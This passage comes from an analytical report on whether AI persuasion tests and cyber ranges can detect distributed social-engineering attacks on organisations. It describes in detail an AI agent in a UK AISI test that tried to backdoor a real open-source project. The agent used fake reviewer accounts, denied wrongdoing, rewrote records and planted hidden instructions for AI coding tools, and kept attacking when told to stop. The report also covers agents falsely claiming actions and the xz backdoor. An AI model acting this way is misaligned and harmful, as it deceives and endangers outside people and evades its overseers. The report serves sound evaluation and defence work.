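The researchers found some pattern in what drove manipulation. In tasks where models could misstate facts, such as sales, their manipulation depended mostly on how much they needed it to succeed. In tasks where they could mislead others about their future actions, such as bargaining, instructions and rewards mattered more. Before running the inbox task, the researchers predicted that it would fit the second pattern, and it did. But the difference between the two groups of tasks was not statistically significant in their strictest test.

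These results measure how much models manipulate in simulations, which may have little to do with how well they persuade people. Persuasive skill may be more consistent. Chen and colleagues found Claude models the most persuasive on political questions, and Hackenburg and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 for their donation experiment because it had consistently done best in their earlier ones. But those were all text exchanges about politics, so they don't show that the same model would be best at selling investments, for example. The DeepMind researchers concluded that Gemini 3 Pro's results in one subject were a poor guide to its results in another.

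### How developers use the results

Google DeepMind published earlier results from its method in two 2025 documents about Gemini 3 Pro. These were the model card, which describes the model and its test results, and a report under the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on checking its models for dangerous capabilities. The March 2026 paper added the cue counts and more detailed results by subject and country.

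Akbulut and colleagues say that their evaluation can help govern the release of new models, but not how much influence would be too much. Their main measure, an odds ratio, would be awkward to use as a limit. The same model's ratio for flipping beliefs was 3.44 in finance and 1.42 in health, so a developer would first have to decide which subject counted. The ratio also depends on the cards the model is compared with, because more persuasive cards would lower it without making the model any safer.

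They note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also referred to manipulation or related ideas in public documents. Referring to a risk is a much weaker commitment than measuring it before every release or specifying which result would stop a release.

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers, so their tests measure small changes in belief and use small sums of money. A regulator relying on these tests would have to judge whether a model that gets someone to stake a dollar could also get them to hand over their savings.

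### What the tests establish well

The evidence is strongest on the narrow question of whether a conversation with an AI can change what a person thinks. A follow-up makes it unlikely that participants were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from their opinion experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

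The AI's lead over people is also robust, at least for text conversations between strangers. In two of the experiments, participants dropped out at different rates depending on whom they talked to, but the AI stayed ahead even when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the people who left. Its advantage held for all ten policy proposals, and the highest estimate for any individual human persuader was four points below the AI's average.

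One-on-one influence tests are well suited to assessing scams that depend on persuading one person, such as the fake chief executive's request for gift cards at DirecTech. A model that can out-argue champion debaters and raise three times as much as professional fundraisers has at least some of the skills such a scam requires.

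## Can one-on-one tests detect the attack?

A model that can out-argue debating champions is plainly worth worrying about. It is harder to know what to make of a model that does badly on the same test. A developer might take the low score as a sign that the model poses little danger to organisations, but there is a short argument against doing so:

1. One-on-one influence tests measure how far one person's beliefs or actions change after an exchange with an AI, or a series of exchanges.
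2. A distributed attack can succeed with little or no such change in anyone.
3. The attack also needs abilities that these tests don't exercise, such as mapping an organisation's procedures, putting requests in the right order, remembering what each desk granted and running several false identities.
4. So a low score doesn't show that an organisation is safe from the model.

The first premise holds for all the main experiments. Even Heiding and colleagues' phishing trial counted each click separately, and nothing one person did could help the AI with the next person.

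The second premise is easier to accept for beliefs than for actions. The museum thief never changed the front desk clerk's view of who belongs on the visitor list, but the clerk did add the courier's name to it.

The main results of one-on-one tests show how much *more* often people do what the AI wants than a comparison group does, not how often they do it. Suppose a front desk adds 95% of the names that arrive on a correctly completed form. An AI that writes to the desk can beat the form by at most five percentage points. If it also succeeds 95% of the time, its odds ratio is 1, the same as for a model with no influence. Yet an attacker who needs five such requests granted gets all five about 77% of the time. The more routine a request is, the less room a model has to beat the comparison group, and distributed attacks consist of routine requests.

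A tester could avoid this problem by comparing the AI with a control in which nobody asks, since the desk would then add nobody. Akbulut and colleagues instead compared the AI with persuasive cards.

As for the third premise, the researchers in the Google DeepMind studies chose the participant, the subject and the goal, so Gemini only had to talk. In the policy studies, they also stopped participants from leaving the browser window, so nobody could look up the campaign groups and find out they were fictitious. This made Gemini's job easier than a fraudster's, since an employee can hang up and call the real person back. Gemini also never had to find out who could approve which request, use one person's answer to get something from somebody else, or take on a second identity. In a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent did invent an independent reviewer to vouch for its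 malicious code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The conclusion depends on the second premise, that an attack can succeed without changing anyone much. Without it, the third premise would support the opposite conclusion. If an attack needed both persuasive skill and planning, a model with no persuasive skill would fail however well it planned, so a low score would be reassuring. The untested abilities matter because they make a high score hard to interpret too, since a very persuasive model may not know which form to send.

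### Two made-up models

A test could be badly misleading. In a hypothetical case, two AI models are trying to gain control of a company's payments to suppliers. Each can make one large request, asking someone in finance to hand over control, or five small requests to five different desks. The developer tests only large requests.

| Chance of success | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One large request | 10% | 2% |
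| Each small request | 50% | 90% |
| All five small requests | 3% | 59% |

The last row is the fifth power of the chance of winning one small request, or 0.5⁵ for A and 0.9⁵ for B.

On the test, A looks five times as dangerous as B, but B is about 19 times as likely as A to succeed with five small requests. B is still more likely to succeed if each model uses its better route, because A's best chance is the 10% it gets from the large request. B's chance would exceed that even if the attack took 21 small requests instead of five.

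The 3% and 59% were calculated for desks that answer independently, but B's chance of winning all five requests is at least as high as A's however the desks' answers are related. A can't win all five more often than it wins any one of them, so its chance is at most 50%. B loses each request 10% of the time, so it loses at least one of the five at most 50% of the time and wins all five at least 50% of the time.

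The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that a test can rank two models in the wrong order. It is not evidence that real models often differ this way, and a developer might never come across such a pair.

### Why not test small requests?

The example seems to suggest a remedy, which is to test models on small requests. Each small request is an act of persuasion under the DeepMind definition. A would succeed at 50% of these requests and B at 90%, so the test would rank the models correctly. Developers could run such a test, and researchers have already built something similar.

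In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play a con artist who messages an AI agent that manages someone's money. The con artist might pose as a person the owner trusts and ask for $50 for parking, then work up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery. The attack succeeds if money leaves the account or sensitive information leaks, regardless of how the agent interpreted the situation. In the hardest tasks, accomplices intercept the agent's attempts to check the story and tell the agent it is true. On the Chinese-language tasks, the success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small model.

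This test is a much better guide to fraud than a rating from 0 to 100, but it doesn't cover a distributed attack, because one agent receives the whole series of requests and could work out their combined purpose. He and colleagues also wrote the attack plans themselves, spending about an hour on each task, so the attacker never had to discover a procedure or decide what to ask for first. They used the same attacker throughout in order to compare victims, but a developer could keep the victim the same and compare attackers.

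The results also suggest why a chain of approvals needs its own test. The agents often claimed to have done things they hadn't, such as calling the police. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 such claims in 160 Chinese tasks. Such a claim may do little damage in a single conversation if no money moves. But if an agent at a help desk falsely recorded that it had verified a caller, the manager and the administrator would both rely on that record.

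Estimates of a whole attack's risk based on single requests are also less precise than they look. Suppose a model succeeds at 90 of 100 small requests in a trial. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%, so its chance of succeeding at five in a row could be from 38% to 75%. Even that range assumes that the success of one request doesn't affect the next, but Honan's attackers got through their second call to Amazon by using the card they had added in the first.

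Even if it used small requests, a test that gives the AI one conversation with one person would miss influence that reaches that person through several sources. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post about AI advisers in government, argues that people wrongly picture persuasion as a salesman working on a customer. In the post's main scenario, an AI tells a politician that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The politician then hears similar things from the chief of staff, a think tank report and a flood of constituents' emails, much of which traces back to the same AI. The scenario is hypothetical, and it isn't a distributed attack, because it depends on persuading the politician, who decides what happens to the adviser.

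Developers should still test whether people grant small requests, because the results would be more relevant to this attack than measurements of how much people change their opinions about public policy. But they can't test the attack itself one-on-one, because they would have to involve several people, let the attacker use what each one grants, and measure what the organisation loses.

### Does persuasive skill predict success anyway?

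A one-on-one persuasion test can be useful without measuring every ability a distributed attack requires. Employers learn something from exam results even when the job involves no exams. If models that argue well also tend to plan well, perhaps because both skills depend on general ability, a low persuasion score is evidence, though not proof, that a model would fail at a distributed attack.

A low score on a one-on-one persuasion test is more reassuring when scores are closely linked to the ability to carry out the attack. Suppose one model in five could carry it out, and that 80% of those models score high on the test, compared with 20% of the others. A low score would then lower the chance that a given model could carry out the attack from 20% to about 6%. If both groups were equally likely to score high, a low score would leave the chance at 20%.

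There is slight evidence that models good at persuasion are also good at cyberattacks. Claude Opus 4.6 raised more for charity than professional canvassers did, and it was the second-best model on a simulated attack on a company network in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). But that is only one model, and neither Zaman and colleagues' simulations nor the DeepMind studies found that results in one task or subject were a good guide to results in another. It is therefore risky to assume that skill at political argument carries over to help desk requests.

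Safety training could also break the link between a model's persuasion score and the other abilities this attack requires. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in safeguards on health topics may partly explain why it had less influence there. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. A model that holds back when giving health advice can still fill in a form or remember what a desk granted. If a developer lowers a model's persuasion score by training it to argue less forcefully, the new score is weak evidence about those other abilities.

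None of these studies measured whether a model's influence on one person predicts its success against an organisation. A developer who is reassured by a low score on a one-on-one test is therefore guessing that the two are strongly linked.

### Known attacks relied on lies

The attackers in the Honan case lied to Amazon and Apple about who they were, and Clorox alleges that the caller to its help desk did the same. If attackers almost always have to deceive somebody, then a model that can't deceive people can't carry out the attack, and a manipulation test is a sensible way to check for the danger.

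These attacks do involve lies, but the argument requires only that nobody weighs the outcome and agrees to it. The people involved may well hold false beliefs. Telling these lies is also very easy. The person who impersonated Honan in a call to Apple failed the security questions and still got a temporary password.

To rule out attacks like these, a test would have to show that the model can't get a clerk to accept a false name on a routine request. Most current tests use a much harder task, such as changing someone's view of a public policy in 15 minutes. A model could fail at that and still be able to get a clerk to accept a false name.

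Known attacks may also be a skewed sample, because investigators can probably recognise a fraudulent phone call more easily than a form that looked correct. This makes the lack of known examples weaker evidence that quieter attacks are rare, though it doesn't show that they are common.

### A claim the researchers never made

The people who run influence tests could reasonably object that they never claimed to measure the security of organisations. In the DeepMind paper, Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one person at a time, tested only text, and covered only cases in which the AI itself does the manipulating. They did not assess the risk of people using an AI to produce deceptive material for their own campaigns. That limit alone would exclude a criminal who has an AI draft five requests and then sends them personally.

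This is a good defence of the researchers, but it doesn't affect the conclusion about what anyone may infer from a low score. The people who draw that inference often didn't run the test and may have seen the results only in a model card. A company considering buying access to a model could easily assume that a reassuring result on manipulation also covers fraud against its own help desk. The paper doesn't encourage that reading, and it is unclear how many people make this mistake.

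### Do cyber evaluations fill the gap?

As well as influence tests, leading models go through cyber evaluations, which seem suited to catching an attack on a company's accounts. These evaluations often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers measure attack or defence skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its ranges as networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into chains of attack.

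One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attacker has to steal data from a protected database, which involves reconnaissance, stealing login details and moving from machine to machine, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts.

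A range like this tests some abilities that conversations leave out. The model has to map an unfamiliar system, take steps in a workable order and use what it gained from one step in the next. But the chains begin "at the point of initial network access", and attackers call help desks to get that access. AISI likewise concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies "where access to a network has been gained".

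AISI's hardest range is Zero Energy, which it reported on in December 2026. The range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way to break in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a fictional company doing sensitive research, with separate zones for corporate systems, management and research. The models started with network access but no login details, and had to obtain the hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research zone's administrator account.

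Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards for the test.

Help Net Security reports that this fictional company's range had no real users, no security team and no cloud identity provider, the outside service that many firms use to manage logins. Its description of the range also includes no simulated staff to whom a model could send a request. The models worked with network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, and they could reach their goal without anybody's approval.

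The models also began further into the network than AISI intended, because a configuration error let them fake connections from inside it. AISI, as quoted by Mathur, calls this "a position of assumed compromise". It notes that a real attacker would still have to get in and avoid the security team. AISI plans to test the next version from outside the network as well as inside. That will be a fairer test of breaking in, but the models will still have to get in through software unless the company also has a simulated help desk.

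AISI calls social engineering "a recognised component of cyber tradecraft" in a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But its efforts to make cyber ranges more realistic have focused on computers. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes adding a variety of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software. Simulating employees is also feasible, since *Chimera* (2025) uses AI agents to play each employee of a firm, though its purpose is to study insiders who attack their employer.

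Some cyber tests outside AISI have a similar emphasis. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for short challenges in attacking networks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evasion. OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk "Critical", its highest level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The second criterion is broad enough to include an attack that works through staff. But a distributed attack needn't be novel, since it consists of requests that staff handle every week, and its target may be poorly defended. A model could therefore carry one out without reaching the Critical level.

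Running both kinds of evaluation could still miss the attack, because influence tests include people but no organisation, and the long series of steps in these ranges involves no people. A model could do badly on both and still be good at sending plausible requests to the right staff in the right order.

A low influence score can also be less reassuring when a model has technical skill, because a model that needs less from staff doesn't have to be as good at dealing with them. Suppose models A and B could each replace three of their five small requests by breaking into systems. With two requests left, A's chance of getting all its requests granted would rise from 3% to 25%, and B's from 59% to 81%.

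### The argument that remains

Leading models now do so well on influence tests and cyber ranges that few people would cite a low score as evidence that they are safe. The argument matters more for weaker models, which a developer might release with fewer precautions, and for models whose scores fell after safety training. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, need particular care because users can often remove their safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on its cyber tests.

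A low influence score doesn't by itself show that a model would fail to get several people to grant the ordinary requests that add up to a compromise. The score measures how much a model's words add to what people would have done anyway, while a distributed attack depends on how often people say yes. This narrower version of the argument holds despite the objections, since it doesn't depend on how common models like B are or on the abilities that influence tests leave out.

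## What AI attackers have done, and how to test a whole organisation

AISI's cyber ranges have no simulated staff for a model to approach. In July 2026, a model attempting one of the ranges approached real people instead.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared an existing range with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs, including 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, about a fifth of its total, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent pursuing one plan. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions that the two models may not have faced matching conditions, so the numbers are a poor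 basis for comparing them.

AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive to find out the most the models could do. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes misbehaved even with the right instructions.

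The most serious attempt lasted 34 hours. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with the range and settled on two software developers, neither of whom had anything to do with AISI, because of chance matches with names in the exercise. The agent planned to insert malicious code into a program that one of them maintained, wait for an automatic update to install it on a machine inside the range, and then take over that machine. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches a target through software the target relies on.

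The program was open source, so anyone could propose a change, but a maintainer had to accept it. The agent submitted a working bug fix with malicious code hidden in it. It used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, then thanked that user from the first account for the independent check. The agent also sent the developers files and messages under invented identities, and left hidden instructions for AI coding tools that might read the project's pages.

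The attempt failed because people were careful. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and vouched for itself from the second account. It tried three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after somebody caught it, but the maintainer closed the request. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, that this depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

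The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI staff noticed it only on 28 July, when a general security alert flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. They then stopped every run within an hour.

One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts. A company that assessed each attempt separately would have missed that the later agents started with accounts the first one had to create.

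### Several identities, but one decision

The agent's false identities all pushed for the same decision, to accept one change to one program. A single maintainer could make that decision and see what both accounts had posted about it. The attack therefore fails the first condition of the definition, that different people must grant separate acts, although the false identities make it look distributed. The messages to the other developer and the instructions for AI tools were alternative ways in, and the agent needed only one to work.

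The attack also doesn't meet the third condition. The maintainer was deciding whether to add a stranger's code to the program, and an automatic update was then supposed to distribute it.

The public setting helped the defenders because Demir's warning appeared on the same page as the code, so anyone reading a later version could see that somebody had objected to an earlier one. In a distributed attack, the people who grant the requests have no shared page where they can see each other's objections.

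The agent in this incident showed some of the abilities a distributed attack needs. It ran several identities, made them support one another and changed its approach after refusals. But it chose its target by mistake, and it never had to work out who in an organisation could approve what.

In another case, described in a post by Anthropic (2026), an autonomous agent put pressure on a single reviewer. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected its code, the agent published an article attacking the maintainer's reputation to force a change of mind.

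### Did the agent know that the people were real?

AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent explicitly considered the question in its reasoning, according to iTnews, and referred to its targets as "personas". If it mistook them for characters in the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence of what models will do to people they recognise as real.

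Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator generating the responses so that nothing reached the internet.

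After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 samples.

An honest mistake therefore doesn't explain the behaviour well. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", because the model's invalid arguments always supported the conclusion that allowed it to continue. Their experiments were simulations, though, so a model that said its surroundings were fake would have been right.

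They also ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges to see whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. When Mythos 5 didn't deliver an attack, the main stated reason was a practical obstacle, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

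Two of these results are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it got were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real network. The newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment.

These experiments measure whether a model will attack people when nobody has asked it to. A criminal would ask it to, so to assess the risk of criminal use, testers need to know how well a model can attack an organisation when it is trying to.

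### The xz backdoor

A human attacker had already used false identities against an open-source project and got much further. The project was xz Utils, a free compression program that many versions of Linux include. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that remote logins on some Linux systems had been using too much processing power because the latest releases of xz contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the system.

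According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the attacker, using the name Jia Tan, sent a harmless first contribution in October 2021 and followed it with months of useful fixes. Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby. From April 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project over to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

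Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published a release in March 2023. The complainers' email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented them, though nobody has proved it.

So far, the campaign had mostly aimed to persuade one man, but control of xz did not give Jia Tan access to anyone's server. People usually get Linux as a distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, whose developers choose which version of each program to include. Jia Tan published the first backdoored release on 24 February 2024, and Debian added it to its development version two days later. Jia Tan also emailed a Fedora developer to get the release into Fedora 40. In late March, a "Hans Jansen", whose earlier patches had helped prepare for the backdoor, asked Debian to take the second backdoored release, and Debian did so within two days.

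The distributions' part in this fits the definition well. Their developers routinely accept new releases from a program's recognised maintainer, and nobody at Debian was deciding whether Jia Tan should be able to break into servers. Checking the public source code would not have shown them the whole backdoor, because part of it was only in the packaged release, as Freund discovered.

Collin is harder to classify. He considered whether to share control of xz with Jia Tan, and the rest of the attack depended on his decision. He was persuaded in the everyday sense, though he did not know why Jia Tan wanted control. The attack was therefore a hybrid, in which the attacker worked on one person for months and then relied on routine grants from people who trusted the result. A one-on-one influence test would be relevant to the first part but much less so to the second.

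The attacker also nearly lost the route into servers. On 29 February, a developer proposed removing the link between xz and a component that the login software used, which would apparently have defeated the attack. The change was one of several meant to reduce the component's reliance on other programs, and the component's developers accepted it on 5 March. Models that assume attackers never lose what they have gained cannot account for this kind of accident.

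Access limits helped less, because access to GitHub, the site that hosted the code, was enough for the attack. In Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin explains that Jia Tan could reach only what was on GitHub, while only Collin had access to the project's main website.

Jia Tan did useful work for about 28 months before submitting any malicious code. AISI's agent had no such record when it asked a stranger to accept its code. An AI could in principle build up a record too, and in many projects at once, so the agent's failure in 34 hours is weak evidence about whether a slower campaign would work.

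### Phishing in a simulated Enron

Neither case involved an attacker working inside a company. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) simulated phishing among employees of Enron, an American energy company whose internal emails became public after it collapsed. The researchers built a network from about 34,000 emails between 149 people, with an AI agent playing each person.

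Some agents then became attackers who controlled a colleague's account and sent phishing emails. An attack succeeded if the recipient clicked a link or opened an attachment. The researchers had told the recipients to watch for phishing, and mixed in about eight phishing emails for every 100 genuine ones.

They measured detection by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the recipient rates a randomly chosen phishing email as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that genuine emails tended to look more suspicious than phishing emails.

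With one compromised account, the recipients' AUC was 0.734, so they ranked the pair correctly about 73% of the time. The researchers then gave the attackers a second account. In one setup, the attackers used old emails from both accounts but wrote to the target from only one. In the other, they sent the phishing email from one account and supporting messages from the other. The researchers also tried three automatic detectors on the same emails.

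| Who judged the emails | One account | Two accounts pooling old emails | Two accounts sending messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated recipients | 0.734 | 0.708 | 0.604 |
| Glimpse | 0.513 | 0.542 | 0.584 |
| BERT-A | 0.599 | 0.607 | 0.486 |
| BERT-B | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.452 |

Supporting messages made the phishing considerably harder for the simulated recipients to spot. Miao and colleagues also write that attacks from several accounts "consistently evade detection more effectively", but their own results contradict this. The detector Glimpse scored higher against two, three, four or five accounts than against one, although its one-account score of 0.513 was close to guessing and had little room to fall.

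The attackers also did not gain steadily from using more accounts. When the accounts sent supporting messages, the recipients' AUC rose from 0.604 with two accounts to 0.644 with three and 0.704 with four, then fell to 0.654 with five.

The sender's position seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of accounts. A single account belonging to the target's manager's manager brought the AUC down to 0.463. An account in a department that occasionally worked with the target's brought it down to 0.524, and a teammate's account brought it down to 0.621. With 100 phishing emails for each relationship, each figure could easily be off by about 0.05, but the gap between the senior manager and the teammate is too large to be due to chance alone.

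An AUC also doesn't measure how many people clicked. It can fall because people trust phishing emails more or because they trust genuine ones less, and a company would want to know which.

Even the two-account attack wasn't distributed, because both accounts were trying to get the same person to make one click. Miao and colleagues leave attacks that spread several steps across several people to future work.

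### The missing experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have required an AI to get different permissions from different staff, but the field moves quickly and one may well exist.

Several studies come close to testing a distributed attack on an organisation. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025), an AI agent poses as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency to extract information, but it targets only one other agent. In experiments by He and colleagues, an AI con artist sent a series of requests, but also to only one agent. The Enron simulation had many staff, but the attack succeeded if one of them clicked. *Chimera* simulates companies of 20 people who email each other, hold meetings and have access only to what their roles require. Its attackers steal data and sabotage systems, and it was built to produce activity logs for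 training software that detects malicious insiders.

Most parts of an organisation-level test therefore already exist. Such a test would score whether an attacker compromised the organisation's assets, regardless of what any one employee came to believe.

### What the test would contain

The testers must first choose a protected asset and define its loss clearly enough for software to check. In a simulated company, the asset could be the payments system, and the attacker would win if a dummy payment reached a particular account. This avoids arguments about whether anyone was actually deceived.

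Each simulated employee should see only what the same person would see in a real company. For example, the finance administrator sees the ticket but doesn't hear the phone call that started it. If every employee could read every message, they would know more than real staff do, and the test would probably make the company look safer than it is.

Tickets and approvals in the test have to work, so that if the help desk resets a login, the attacker can use that login at the next desk. A test in which staff only say yes or no would leave out what made the Honan attack work, where a card added in one call was accepted as proof of identity in the next.

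The test also needs honest requests, including awkward ones such as the one from the accountant with a new phone, because otherwise staff could score perfectly by refusing everything. Honest requests also show whether an alarm gives too many false warnings to be usable. Suppose a company handles 2,000 honest requests in a week and an alarm wrongly flags 1% of them. If the alarm also catches one real attack that week, only one of its 21 warnings is genuine, and staff may have stopped reading them before it arrives.

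Testers should vary who can see earlier refusals. In one version, no desk can see any. In another, each desk can see its own, and in a third, every desk can see them all. If the attacker's success rate barely changes between versions, sharing refusals does little to stop the attack.

A single success rate would hide too much, so the test needs at least three scores:

- Compromise: how often the attacker gets the asset, and how far it gets when it fails.
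- Detection: how often somebody stops the attack before the loss, and how many honest requests the company wrongly blocks.
- Cost: what the attacker spends in money, time and requests, and how much longer honest staff have to wait.

Testers still couldn't tell from these scores whether an attack was distributed. To find out, they can give one employee all the requests that separate desks had granted. If that employee refuses the whole set, the attack worked because it divided the requests. Testers can also rerun the attack with one desk refusing everything. If the attack still succeeds by the same route, it didn't depend on that desk.

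Testers should also compare the AI with a simple script that sends correctly completed forms in a fixed order. If the script does just as well, the weakness lies in the company's procedures and the AI's skill adds nothing. Testers could give the AI the procedures in only half of the runs to find out whether it can discover them for itself.

These tests need many runs. If an attacker fails in all of 12 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at AISI's hardest range was $168 a run. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, not including the cost of simulated staff.

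### Who should play the staff?

AI agents are the only practical choice for hundreds of runs. People rated the logs that agents produced in *Chimera* about as realistic as logs from a real exercise with human participants. Insider-detection programs averaged 0.83 out of 1 on these logs, compared with 0.99 on an older synthetic dataset, so older synthetic data may have made detection look too easy.

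But a simulated company can behave unrealistically even when its individual messages are plausible, as Miao and colleagues found when they compared their simulated Enron with the real one. Even with a month of old emails and a detailed professional profile, the simulated employees gradually stopped initiating conversations, and the network went quiet. The researchers fixed this by having 10% of the accounts send real historical emails on schedule. The other accounts then wrote too much, and the researchers suspect this is because developers train AI models to be helpful.

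Timing was also a problem. The agents sent too many replies when the simulation woke them at fixed intervals, and they failed to reproduce the rhythm of a working day when they decided when to check their email. Timing each agent's activity with a statistical model fitted to the real emails worked best. In that model, sending one message makes another more likely for a while.

Both faults would probably help an attacker. Employees who are too eager to reply may grant too much, and employees who never start a conversation won't ring a colleague about an odd request. A test that doesn't correct for these faults could exaggerate the danger. The instruction to watch for phishing tends to make the test understate it, because real employees don't see a warning every time they open an email.

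The corrections improved the simulation of who emailed whom and when, but they don't show that simulated staff grant requests as often as real staff do. Simulated staff also have weaknesses that people lack, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document, and if one model plays everybody, they are all likely to make the same mistakes. An attacker that recognises the simulation may also behave differently, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in AISI's scenarios. This matters less when testers have told the attacker to win than when they are checking whether it misbehaves, but an attacker told to win could still refuse or hold back.

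Human volunteers avoid most of these problems. *Chimera* describes TWOS, an earlier five-day contest in which students attacked and defended a controlled environment. It produced more authentic behaviour than software could, but it had only six teams. *Toss If Perishable* (2026) describes a training exercise in which people investigated a staged intrusion and requested data through a ticketing system. The system replaced the face-to-face requests of an earlier scenario, so a similar exercise could compare what staff notice in person with what they notice in a ticket. Volunteers can agree in advance to some deception and learn the truth afterwards. But people who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than usual, and students aren't under pressure from a manager to get payments out.

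In an authorised penetration test, a company hires people to attack it. This is the most realistic option because the staff, records and time pressure are all real, but it also raises the hardest ethical problems. Employees can't consent to a specific test without spoiling it, and those who grant a request may fear for their jobs, so the testers should report results by desk and leave out names. The company can authorise attacks only on itself. Honan's attackers used information from Amazon to get into his Apple account, and neither company could have given permission to test the other.

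| | Realism | Ethics | Expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated staff | Lowest: they reply too much and seldom start conversations | Few concerns if nothing can reach real people | Low per run, so hundreds are feasible |
| Human volunteers | Higher, but they know it is an exercise | Consent beforehand, explanation afterwards | High per run, so samples are small |
| Authorised penetration test | Highest | Staff can't consent individually, and outsiders must stay out of it | Highest, with few repeats |

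An AI attacker makes a live test riskier because it may act outside the company that gave permission. After the July incident, AISI decided to limit internet access in its ranges, monitor runs as they happen and check that each task has a solution within the rules. A company that used an AI attacker to test its own help desk would need all three measures, as well as a person ready to stop the run.

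The methods would work better together. Testers could first measure how often volunteers grant each small request through a realistic ticketing system, then adjust the simulated staff to grant it about as often. Hundreds of simulated attacks would show which combinations of requests are dangerous. Human testers could then try the few most dangerous combinations in a penetration test of the real company.

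## Defences that connect separate requests

A company that did badly on an organisation-level test would probably respond by training its staff to notice suspicious calls and emails.

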